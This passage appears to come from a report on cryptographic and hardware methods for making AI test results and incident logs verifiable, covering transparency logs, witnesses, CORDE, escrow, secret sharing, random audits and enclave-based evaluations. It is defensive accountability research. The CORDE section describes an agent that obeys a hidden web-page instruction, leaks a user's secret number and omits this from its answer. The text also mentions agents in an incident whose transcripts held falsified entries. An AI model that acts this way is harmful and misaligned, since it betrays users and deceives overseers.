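Readers can also check that a later log only adds to an earlier one. Suppose the custodian entered the first six commitments on Monday and the last two on Tuesday. Monday's root was the hash of h1234 and h56. On Tuesday the custodian supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The reader hashes h1234 and h56 together, which should give Monday's root, and then calculates Tuesday's root from all three hashes. Both results match only if Monday's six entries are still in the log, unchanged and in the same order. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to six. One new hash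 is enough there, because the old root is a complete branch of the new tree.

This *consistency proof* is useful only to someone who kept an earlier root. A reader seeing the log for the first time can't tell whether the custodian rewrote it before then.

### Removing part of a report

An evaluator can also build a small tree inside each report. Suppose it divides report 6 into four fields: the model version, the score, the language of the requests, and the requests themselves. It commits to each field with a separate nonce, builds a tree over the four commitments, and uses that tree's root as C6.

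A custodian can keep the language and the requests private by supplying only their commitments and opening the other two fields. The reader calculates C6 from the four commitments and finds it in the log. This shows the reader that 61.4 is the original score and that the custodian has withheld two fields. If the custodian had changed the score or left out a field without supplying its commitment, the reader's result would not match C6.

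The evaluator has to fix the number, order and names of the fields in advance. Otherwise the custodian could supply one hash that covers both the language and the requests, and readers would not know how many fields were missing. The custodian could also withhold the score and let readers assume it had withheld something dangerous. The separate nonces matter most for the language field, since there are only about 7,000 languages to guess from.

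This method works best for short, standard fields. An evaluator could commit to a long discussion paragraph by paragraph, but a custodian would then have to withhold a whole paragraph to remove one name.

### Two versions of the same log

A custodian who shows eight reports to the regulator and seven to customers, as in the earlier example, can keep a separate log for each audience. Each log's inclusion and consistency proofs are valid, so neither the regulator nor the customers can detect this *split view* from their own log.

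Readers can detect a split view by comparing the signed roots they have received, which researchers call *gossip*. In the protocols that Chuat and colleagues designed for the web, a browser sends the latest root it knows to each website it visits and receives one that another visitor may have left there. Two signed roots for the same number of entries should be identical. If they differ, anyone can use the signatures to verify that the operator signed conflicting versions of the log.

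Gossip works only if at least two honest readers have seen different versions of the log and can communicate in a way the custodian can't block. An attacker who controls a reader's whole connection can prevent this. Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018) reported in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* that no gossip system was widely deployed, which they attributed to privacy concerns and practical difficulties. Several major browsers already relied on Certificate Transparency logs by then. Gossip might be easier for readers of AI test reports, because a regulator or a newspaper could post the root it had received on its own website.

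Readers find it much harder to compare what they see if they can communicate only through the operator's service. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) proposes a system for messaging apps in which users confirm each other's keys through their contacts, with an occasional meeting in person. It assumes that every user is online in every round and acknowledges that the system isn't ready to deploy.

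Another remedy is to have independent witnesses sign the log's roots. A witness keeps the last root it accepted and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, a witness that signs a root attests that it verified this consistency. Witnesses don't read the reports, so even a rival developer could serve as one without learning any secrets.

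*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) calculates that if up to F of a log's 3F + 1 witnesses may be dishonest, readers need 2F + 1 signatures on each root. With four witnesses, one of whom may be dishonest, readers should require three signatures. Two conflicting roots would then need six signatures between them, so at least two witnesses would have to sign both. At least one of those two is honest and would refuse to sign the second root.

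| Witnesses | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Signatures required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

As the last row shows, one honest witness is enough if readers require every signature. But then any witness who is offline or refuses to sign can stop readers from accepting a new root. Extra witnesses make the log more reliable. With four witnesses and three required signatures, the three honest ones must always be online, because the dishonest one may refuse to sign. With eight witnesses and five required signatures, each needs to be online only three-quarters of the time under Meiklejohn and colleagues' formula.

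These guarantees hold only if all readers rely on the same set of witnesses. If customers trusted one set and the regulator trusted another, the custodian could show each set a different log.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-tested logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that makes website certificates public. A certificate is a signed file that a browser uses to check which website it has reached. If a company issues one to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate a bank. Website owners therefore search the logs for certificates they never requested.

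When someone submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed receipt, promising to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. Google introduced these receipts because websites could not wait up to a day for a new certificate, according to the blog Educated Guesswork. Several organisations run monitors, programs that download the entries and check them against the signed roots.

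On 28 February 2017, Andrew Ayer, who runs one of the monitors, reported that Venafi, a security company, had signed two roots for its log that no valid consistency proof could connect (Ayer, 2017, *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*). One root covered 90,161 entries, and the other, signed about nine minutes later, covered 90,167. The certificate at one position in the log also differed from the one Ayer had recorded there earlier.

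Venafi explained that its backups had failed during an outage at Amazon's cloud storage service. When its server restarted, it loaded an old backup and signed a root for an out-of-date version of the log. Venafi took that version offline after about two minutes, but nine monitors had already received the root. The company said it had lost no certificates.

Ben Laurie of Google argued that browsers should keep accepting the log if Venafi could show that every certificate was still there. Ryan Sleevi, of the Chromium browser project, replied with a hypothetical case in which an operator signs a bad root, issues a receipt for certificate Z, and then signs a good root without Z. Nobody else can know that Z is missing until someone produces the receipt. Venafi answered that it had issued no receipts between the two roots, but outsiders could not check this. Ayer wanted browsers to drop any log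 with inconsistent roots, because an operator can't take back a signature and automatic checks would keep reporting the inconsistency indefinitely.

Someone with a receipt can discover that a promised record was left out by asking for the inclusion proof. In March 2025, Chrome's automated checks repeatedly found that two logs run by DigiCert, a certificate company, were missing certificates that had valid receipts. Chrome retired both logs, as DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*. An evaluator with a receipt for report 6 could likewise prove that the custodian had left the report out, provided the evaluator's contract allowed it to show the receipt.

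In a later talk, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the logs. In six cases operators never honoured some of their receipts, and in four they signed inconsistent roots. He attributed most of the failures to the software's design or the way it stored data. None of the causes he identified was deliberate deception by an operator, though four remained unknown. This record is strong evidence that outsiders can catch accidents, but weaker evidence that they can catch an operator who carefully shows a false log to a few chosen victims.

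A single flipped bit can end a log. This happened in 2021 to a DigiCert log, where one entry no longer matched its hash in the tree. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how Ayer's monitor detected the error by downloading the log's 65,569,149 entries, calculating the root and comparing it with the signed one. Google's monitoring also detected the error. According to *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021), nothing suggested that the operator was at fault, but repairing the log would have required breaking the hash function. Websites kept working because browsers require receipts from at least two logs. A custodian of AI records would need a second log for the same reason.

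### Numbering the records

When a log contains records about many developers, a reader interested in only one would have to search the entire log to be sure of finding all of that developer's records. To avoid this, the log's operator can use *sequence numbers*. It numbers each developer's records 1, 2, 3 and so on, and signs each record together with its number. A reader who receives numbers 1 to 5, 7 and 8 can see that 6 is missing.

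If the custodian withheld the last record, there would be no gap in the numbering, so the reader also needs a signed statement of the latest record number. The statement must be recent, because the custodian could otherwise reuse one from before the missing record existed. A reader can ensure this by sending a new random number with the request and checking that the operator signed it along with the answer.

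As with the registration schemes described earlier, the operator has to assign each report's number before the test begins. Otherwise the evaluator could discard one of eight reports and number the rest from 1 to 7.

### Publishing at fixed intervals

A developer may object that publishing one hash for each agent's run would let competitors see how many agents it used. Competitors could also compare weekday and weekend counts to estimate how much human supervision the agents needed.

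Participants in an online discussion about AI agents proposed publishing a commitment to the current state of a private log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. After an incident, the developer could reveal a few entries and give a zero-knowledge proof that they were in the log at the time and that no entry in the log had been changed or removed since. Readers would learn the order of the revealed entries and when each was added, to within 50 milliseconds, but not how many other entries the log contained.

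This would produce 1,728,000 commitments a day, or about 55 megabytes of 256-bit hashes. Each would need a new nonce, because an unchanged log would otherwise give the same hash twice and reveal that nothing had happened. A custodian of test reports could publish once a day instead.

The proposal remains a sketch. Its supporters relied partly on a chatbot's opinion that it was feasible. One sceptic worried about unforeseen leaks, and about what the published commitments might reveal if someone eventually broke the hash function.

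Hiding the amount of activity also prevents readers from counting the entries that the developer keeps closed. An auditor with access to the private log would have to count them instead. The method is better suited to showing whether evidence, such as the agents' message board in the Hugging Face case, was later changed.

### CORDE

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) presents CORDE, a system that allows an act only if it is logged. CORDE was built for private data that users give to an AI service. The service runs in an enclave, so the company that provides it isn't supposed to see the data. But an AI agent often has to send some of the data out, for example in a web search.

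1. Before the agent sends anything, its software writes a declaration with the user's identity, the exact contents, the recipient and a reason.
2. The software submits the declaration to a log that runs in a separate enclave.
3. The log gives the declaration the next number in that user's sequence, stores it, and confirms that it has done so.
4. Only then does the software send the data. Without a confirmation, nothing leaves.

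Certificate Transparency operators can issue a receipt before they add the entry to the log. Waiting for the confirmation avoids this weakness. Ayer recommends similarly requiring certificate log operators to sign and store the new root before they issue a receipt.

In a demonstration, a user gave the agent a secret reference number, told it not to share the number, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent obeyed. Its answer mentioned only the opening hours, but the declaration contained the full outgoing request, including the number. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but it gave the user proof of it.

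To check for missing declarations, the user requests every declaration under their name from the log. The log signs the number of the latest declaration together with a random number the user chose. The user then verifies that every declaration from 1 to the latest is present.

The provider could still try to record declarations in one log and show the user another. CORDE prevents this by having each log create a signing key inside its enclave and never release it. Before submitting any data, the user checks which log the AI service is tied to. The declarations the user later reads must be signed with that log's key.

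Shiina and colleagues measured the delay on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Over 723 tasks, the average time per task rose 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Each task needed 18 to 19 declarations on average, and each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. The model spent nearly all the remaining time generating text, so the percentage would be higher for a faster model. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a declaration.

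The log ran on three servers and could handle about 880 declarations a second. On AppWorld, each agent made about 0.12 declarations a second. At that rate, the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face incident would have made about 144 a second, well within the log's capacity.

Users still have to trust several things:

- the enclave hardware and its manufacturers;
- whoever reviewed the software, unless they review it themselves;
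- the system that identifies users;
- the parts of the software that the automatic checks don't cover, including the program that runs the model.

Shiina and colleagues also exclude attacks that infer data from timing or other physical traces of the computer's activity. They tested the system by deliberately causing failures, but they say these tests are not a formal security proof.

CORDE also doesn't guarantee that the log will remain available. The provider can delete the stored declarations or refuse to hand them over. The user then gets an error rather than a falsely complete list, but may be unable to tell whether the provider is hiding records or the system has crashed. If too many of the log's servers fail at once, the log is lost permanently. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid visible errors because they damage users' trust, but a developer might prefer an error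 to revealing a very bad safety result.

### Using CORDE for safety records

CORDE would need several changes before a custodian could use it for the eight reports. At present only the user, and sometimes the provider, can read a declaration. A safety log would have to publish the number of records and a commitment to each, while the custodian kept the contents private.

All readers would also have to see the same log. In CORDE, each user cares only about their own data, so the provider can safely give different users different logs. With safety records, giving readers different logs would be a split view. To prevent this, someone would have to publish the log's key where every reader could find it, or witnesses would have to sign the log's state. The log would also need copies outside the provider's control, since a developer could otherwise take the record of its own failures offline.

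For evaluators, the most important change to CORDE is to create an entry when a test begins instead of when data leaves an enclave. *Safety cases we can check together* proposes recording the tests behind a system card inside an enclave, with complete transcripts. This would tie the record to the run, but a developer could still run the same test elsewhere and withhold a bad result.

To prevent this, the evaluator could encrypt the questions for test 6 and release the key only to software that had already logged the start of a run. CORDE protects saved conversations in a similar way, by giving their key only to approved software that uses the same log. Nobody could then run test 6 without leaving a numbered entry, unless the questions leaked. If the developer stopped a run after seeing low scores, the entry would remain.

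Certificate Transparency works on the same principle. A company can issue a certificate without logging it, but browsers that require logging will reject it, so an attacker gains little from it. A regulator or a large customer could also refuse any test result without a log entry. This would make unlogged results useless as evidence of safety, but the developer could still test the model in private, using questions similar to those in test 6 to find out in advance whether it was likely to fail.

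Developers could require a log entry before an AI agent takes any action outside its enclave, but the log would be complete only if every route out went through the logging software. That is hard to ensure, as the agents' use of the package store in July showed. Incident reports are even harder to cover, because a person has to notice the failure and decide to write it down. If an employee doesn't report a failure, there will be no gap in the log's numbering to reveal the omission.

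## Who can open a sealed record if its holder refuses?

Nobody can recover a record from its published hash. If the custodian refuses to open report 6, or has destroyed it, readers can see it only if someone else kept a copy or the key to an encrypted copy. An *escrow* arranges this in advance by having one or more outsiders hold a sealed record, or its key, and open the record when a stated condition is met.

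### What an escrow has to store

A 256-bit hash is 32 bytes long, while a report may run to tens of thousands of characters, so C doesn't hold enough information to rebuild report 6.

If the evaluator committed to the score separately and somebody kept the nonce for that commitment, anyone who has the nonce can still recover the score of 61.4 by trying all 1,001 possible values. An escrow for a short field therefore needs to hold only the nonce.

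The evaluator can encrypt the whole report and its nonce with a random key, store copies of the encrypted file in several places, and put the key in escrow. When someone decrypts the file, readers check the contents against the commitment C, so an escrow holder can't substitute a different report. But if the evaluator had encrypted an empty file, nobody would find out until someone decrypted it. A custodian that has seen the report can prevent this by decrypting the file and checking it before signing the receipt.

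### Splitting the key among five holders

A single escrow holder, like a custodian, can open the record early, refuse to open it, or lose the key. *Threshold secret sharing* spreads these risks by splitting the key into shares among several holders. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the five holders can rebuild the key.

Suppose the key is 42. The evaluator picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and writes the formula

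f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

All results are remainders after division by 101. The first holder gets f(1) = 52, the second f(2) = 68, the third f(3) = 90, and the others 17 and 51. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can find the key. For the first three, the calculation is

3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

Without the third holder, the first two know only that the key is the missing share minus 48. That share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each would give a different key, so they learn nothing about the key, however powerful their computers are. Real schemes work the same way with much larger numbers.

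Any three holders can also open the report early or keep it sealed by refusing. The table compares this with other ways of dividing a key. The last column assumes that each holder independently has a 10% chance of losing its share.

| Scheme | Holders needed to open early | Refusals needed to block | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
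| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main society of academic cryptographers, used a 3-of-3 scheme for its 2025 election, in which decrypting the votes required a part of the key from each of three trustees. This was meant to stop any two of them from colluding, but one trustee lost their part, and nobody could decrypt the result. The loss invalidated a month of voting for seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the society decided to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 scheme. The new scheme can survive the loss of one part, but it allows two trustees to collude.

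The 0.9% in the table is too optimistic if the holders have something in common. Five non-profits with the same main donor could all come under pressure at once, and a court could order five holders in one country to open a record or keep it closed.

### Opening on a fixed date

The evaluator could instead set report 6 to open automatically on a chosen date. The evaluator would publish the encrypted report immediately, so that anyone could keep a copy, and readers would get the key later. There are two main ways to delay the key.

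A *time-lock puzzle* hides the key behind a long calculation. The solver squares a number, divides the result by a large fixed number, keeps the remainder, and repeats the process on that remainder billions or trillions of times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. The fixed number is the product of two secret primes. The evaluator knows these primes, so it can compute the answer quickly when it creates the puzzle.

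This method assumes that nobody finds a faster way to do the squarings and that the evaluator keeps the primes secret. It also needs someone willing to run the calculation. The delay is hard to predict. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

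A *timed-release network* can open a record closer to the intended time. Independent operators hold shares of a signing key and jointly sign the number of each round, with a new round perhaps every few seconds. Without contacting the network, the evaluator encrypts report 6 so that the signature for a particular future round will decrypt it. When that round arrives, the operators publish the signature as usual, and anyone can read the report.

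The evaluator then relies on the operators instead of the speed of computers. If enough of them collude, they can sign a future round number today and open every report that depends on it. If the network shuts down before the date, the report stays closed.

With either method, the record opens on the chosen date even if circumstances have changed. If report 6 included its dangerous requests, they would become public even if models in use then still answered them. The evaluator should therefore seal only the score and evaluation method this way. A confidentiality agreement may also forbid publishing an encrypted report that will open later, since that amounts to delayed publication.

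Adding a puzzle to secret sharing can also limit abuse. If each record took a week of computing to open after three holders had combined their shares, three corrupt holders could read a few records but not thousands.

### Opening when enough reports match

An employee who sees a manager hide a test result may be willing to report it only if colleagues report it too. An *allegation escrow* keeps such a report sealed until enough others accuse the same person of the same thing.

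A student can ask Project Callisto to release a report of sexual assault only if someone else accuses the same person. When *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun et al., 2018) was published, Callisto served 13 American universities with more than 100,000 students. The paper cites figures showing that survivors who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, though some of this difference probably reflects who chose to visit the site.

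Callisto is a single trusted party, so whoever runs it or puts pressure on it could read the sealed reports. Arun and colleagues replace it with a group of independent escrows. With five escrows, their protocol works roughly as follows.

1. An employee proves their identity to a certifier and registers with all five escrows, preferably long before they have anything to report. They receive several one-time credentials.
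2. To file a report, the employee connects anonymously and uses one credential. They encrypt the report, split its key among the escrows, and set the number of matching reports required before theirs can open.
3. They also split a hash of a short standard description, such as the name of the accused and the type of offence. The escrows jointly turn this into a code. Identical descriptions give identical codes, but no two escrows can work out the description.
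4. When enough reports match, three escrows can combine their shares. They decrypt the reports, recover the reporters' names, and pass everything to an authority chosen in advance.

Each reporter can set a different threshold. Suppose three people file matching reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. None opens. The report with a threshold of 5 stays sealed because there are only three reports. That leaves two, which is too few for the report with a threshold of 3, so the report with a threshold of 2 has no other report to open with. If a fourth person files a matching report with a threshold of 3, the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 open together, and the one with a threshold of 5 stays sealed.

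An accused manager could file a fake report to find out whether a real one exists. The main deterrent is that the manager's name would be revealed with the others if the reports were opened. A manager could avoid this risk by setting a threshold of 5,000 matching reports, so the protocol lets escrows compare two reports only while both are waiting for the same number of further matches. Escrows also file decoy reports at random times, because a report filed two days after an incident could otherwise point to its author.

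Three of the five escrows can open a report, but the matching step needs all five. If one refuses, the others can identify it and redistribute its share. The remaining four are then safe against only one corrupt member instead of two.

This protocol requires at least two matching reports before it unseals any of them. It would suit staff reports about a pattern of conduct at an AI developer, such as a manager repeatedly asking testers to soften their findings, when each tester knows about only one request. It would work badly for a single serious failure, because only one engineer may have seen it, and that engineer's account could stay sealed forever. By contrast, California gives the developer 15 days to report an incident it has discovered.

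Matching reports is also harder for AI failures. One engineer might call an event "loss of control" and another might call the same event a "security breach", so their reports would not match. Broader categories would let these reports match, but they might also match reports of unrelated events, which would then open too early.

The choice of certifier matters even more. Arun and colleagues suggest that a user's employer could be the certifier. But an AI developer could then certify invented employees and file matching reports in their names until a real report opened. It would lose nothing when the invented names were revealed. A professional body or government office would be a safer certifier, though it would first need a way to check who works for the developer.

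### A declaration opened site by site

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way for North Korea to declare its nuclear sites without giving the United States a list of targets. North Korea would commit to the full list at the start of negotiations, then reveal one site at a time.

The proposal lays a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over a map of North Korea. Each point has a fixed leaf in a Merkle tree, which contains a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. North Korea publishes only the root of the tree. It can later open the commitment for any point with an inclusion proof of 18 hashes.

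Each site's record also has layers. The outer layer might give the site's location and type, and a hash of an inner layer that lists its warheads and nuclear material. North Korea could open the outer layer during talks and the inner one just before an inspection. The outer layer also includes a random number from the inspectors, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number. If the commitment were also timestamped, inspectors would know the earliest and latest dates it could have been made.

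The empty points help inspectors check whether the list is complete. If American satellites detect suspicious activity, the United States can send the coordinates and ask North Korea to open that point. If the declaration includes a site there, inspectors can visit it later. If the point is marked empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection or explain why it won't.

A developer could use the same structure with dates instead of coordinates. For every model and every day, it would commit either to an incident report or to a statement that it knew of no incident. If a journalist later learned of a failure on 11 July, a regulator could ask the developer to open that day's entry. If the entry contained no report, the developer might not have known of the failure at the time, as with the access to the Medicare portal that went unnoticed for weeks. But if its internal messages showed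 that it had known, the regulator could act on the false statement as well as the missing report.

Despite its name, this scheme isn't an escrow in the sense used here, because North Korea keeps the only readable declaration. If North Korea refuses to open a point, the United States has only hashes. Inspectors can treat the refusal as a breach of the agreement, but they can't recover the contents without a copy held elsewhere.

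*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to individual warheads. Whenever a country moves or repairs a warhead, it sends the other country a commitment to an update, which has separate fields for details such as the location, the operation and the people responsible. Each update contains the hash of the previous one for the same warhead. At agreed intervals, the other country picks updates and asks to see particular fields.

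Opening one field can let readers infer what other, sealed fields contain. If an update shows a repair in Texas, the warhead must already have been there in the previous update, because a repair doesn't move it. A custodian that releases reports field by field would have to consider such inferences too. For example, the name of the native speaker who checked the requests in test 6 could reveal what language they were in.

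### Sealing the model itself

The proposal mentioned earlier for recording a system card's tests inside an enclave would also have the developer publish a hash of each released model and put an identical copy in escrow, to be opened under terms fixed in advance. One suggested condition is that public models have already overtaken the escrowed model on every tracked risk. Outsiders could then rerun the tests on the actual model and compare the results with the original transcripts.

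Escrow would also help with incidents. An escrowed copy could have let METR and Redwood run the deactivated model from the Hugging Face attack, if the release conditions had allowed an investigator early access.

The suggested condition, that public models have caught up, is sensible because a model is safer to release once it adds nothing to what attackers can already download. But someone has to decide when this has happened, probably with the same kinds of tests whose results are in dispute, and the developer would have a commercial reason to argue that it hadn't. Until the escrow was opened, thieves would also have a strong reason to steal the model from it. Splitting the key among five holders would reduce this risk, as long as the developer had encrypted the model before handing it over.

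### Checking a random sample

A regulator may be able to check a developer's logs without a full copy of them. It can hold the commitments, leave the logs with the developer, and demand a few at random.

The most detailed AI version is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It is intended for a treaty between rival states such as the United States and China. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic into and out of AI servers and send only the hashes to the other state, the verifier, while the developer keeps the traffic. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the developer has to put the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. Those computers repeat the calculation, check that it complied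 with the treaty, and release little more than the result.

If the developer can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. Unlike with an escrow, nobody else can supply the missing data, but the verifier knows what the failure means under the agreement.

The sample has to be unpredictable. North Korea might prefer to start with sites the Americans already know about, but its declaration would be more convincing if the order were random. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that a state without a treaty partner could use public random numbers to choose which missile silos to let satellites see are empty. A developer could use the NoCherry protocol described earlier to choose logs in the same way.

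Suppose a developer has falsified 1% of a very large collection of logs. The chance that n random draws include at least one false log is

1 − 0.99^n

If 1% of the logs would fail a check, 100 random draws have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and 300 draws have about a 95% chance. The size of the collection hardly affects these odds, so a regulator could check a million logs with 300 draws.

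Random draws are much less likely to find a single false record. If one of 1,000 records is false, 100 draws have only a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance requires 950 draws. If one of 10,000 is false, 100 draws have a 1% chance.

These figures also assume that the checker recognises every false log it draws. About 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack had falsified entries, so a random sample of 50 would include at least one such transcript about 97% of the time, but that transcript's hash could still match the commitment. If a checker recognised only half of all false logs, 100 draws from the collection with 1% false logs would expose the fraud 39% of the time instead of 63%.

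The check is also weaker if a developer can explain away a failed match. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a random bit flip, so a developer that cheated can blame one of the innocent causes. If the regulator overlooks one failure in each set of 100 draws, the developer faces consequences only when the sample contains at least two false logs, and the chance of that is 26%.

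Random checks are therefore good at catching routine falsification but poor at finding the rare, serious incidents that matter most. A regulator should also open every record the developer has marked as serious and follow up outside evidence, as the Americans would with coordinates. For example, if Hugging Face reports a break-in between 11 and 13 July, the regulator can demand all the logs from those days. A random draw will probably miss an incident that the developer files as routine and nobody outside notices.

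### Who judges the condition and who punishes refusal?

A condition for opening a sealed record needs little judgement if it is a date, or a count of matching reports once the categories are fixed. Most useful conditions need more, because someone has to decide whether a software flaw has been fixed, whether public models have caught up, or whether an incident is serious enough to justify opening the logs. *Smart treaties* (2025) examines agreements between states that computer programs would enforce, and concludes that fully automatic enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party has to arbitrate.

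In Perry and Zhukov's warhead system, a program could detect that a train was late, but not whether the excuse was good enough. For example, the rules might allow 72 to 80 hours for a rail journey across Russia. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, Russia can't prove that it kept to the rules, so it marks the update as an exception and reveals its explanation. The United States can then accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

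The share-holders can also act as judges, combining their shares if at least three of the five are convinced that the condition has been met. No separate judge is needed, but readers have to trust the same people to keep the record secret and to know when to release it. If a separate judge decides, the share-holders could still ignore the ruling.

When the developer has the only copy, getting the record opened depends on the consequences of refusing. Cankaya treats cheating as deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught is greater than the expected gain. If hiding an incident is worth $50 million to a developer and random checks would find it 10% of the time, the cost of being caught has to exceed $500 million. In the draft, Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve and regards this as partly a political question.

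The penalty for refusing to open a record also has to hurt the developer at least as much as opening it would, or a developer with a very bad result will refuse. Only someone with power over the developer can impose such a penalty, whether a regulator with legal powers or a large customer that can cancel its contract. A regulator that is the custodian of report 6 is unlikely to punish its own refusal to publish, so people it can't give orders to should hold at least three of the five shares.

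## Can secure hardware or a mathematical proof show that a committed result is true?

Secure hardware and mathematical proofs can each show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without revealing the model. A commitment only fixes the reported score, whereas these methods also tie it to the calculation that produced it. Secure hardware enclaves are fast enough for real evaluations, but readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust, but they are still too slow for the largest models. Neither method shows that the test was a good one.

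### How an enclave works

When an evaluator runs test 6 on someone else's computer, the owner can normally read everything in the computer's memory. The owner can also run a different program and send back an invented result. An enclave should prevent both, and Trask and colleagues explain how.

The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip maker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, so someone who opened the machine and read the memory directly would find only encrypted data.

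Encrypting memory doesn't protect the data if the software inside the enclave leaks it. For example, an administrator who could log in from outside could change the program after the chip had attested to it. The evaluator and the developer therefore need to know exactly which software is running.

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of its software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs these hashes, and the signed statement is the *attestation*.
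2. The software's authors publish source code that always produces exactly the same file (a *reproducible build*). Anyone can build the software and work out which hashes to expect. Without this step, a user would see a hash but not know which program it belonged to.
3. The evaluator and the developer each send the enclave a new random number and get back an attestation that includes it. Each checks the chip maker's certificates, the random number and every hash, and releases data only if everything matches.

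The random number stops anyone from presenting an old attestation as new. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so only that enclave can read the requests.

The lowest layers of code in the chip are secret, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every user of the chip gets the same code, so a cloud provider can't prepare a special version for one victim.

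A cloud provider and a chip maker could break an enclave's guarantees by colluding, so enclaves are not "trustless". Users have to judge that the two have too little to gain from colluding.

### From model to signed score

A Cambridge team built a complete system of this kind for AI tests, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). Its procedure would work like this for test 6.

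1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the requests and the scoring program.
2. An enclave starts and publishes an attestation with a new public key.
3. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted requests and scoring program.
4. The enclave hashes everything it receives and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the scoring program can interfere with the rest of the software.
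5. The enclave releases a single overall result. Its attestation links the score of 61.4 to the hashes of the model, the requests and the scoring program, and goes into a transparency log.

The requests stay hidden from the developer and the model from the evaluator. The evaluator also can't report a score of 61.4 as 96.4, because the chip has signed 61.4.

The team tried this on Amazon's cloud, using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

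| | In an enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's conclusion gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that ratio compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, mostly because Amazon's enclaves couldn't use graphics chips. If test 6 had 1,000 requests and the model wrote 300 tokens for each, the run would take about 45 hours in the enclave and 25 minutes on the graphics chip. The enclave run would still cost only about $17.

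The enclave itself had little effect on accuracy, since a gap of about one point over 500 questions could easily be due to chance. Most of the drop from 58.9% probably came from compressing the model to fit into the enclave. The team stored each parameter in 4 bits, while the graphics chip ran the 16-bit version.

Under this design, a developer can have a compressed model tested and then offer customers the full one. A further attestation shows that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues treat the test as a valid approximation, though the two versions scored 7.5 points apart in their own trial. The compressed model might refuse more or fewer of the requests in test 6 than the full one.

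Readers also have to trust the enclave's maker, which in this trial was Amazon, which also ran the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. But every enclave would then receive the model and the requests, so a flaw in any of them could leak both.

### Google's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model of this class, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model and Google could not see the questions.

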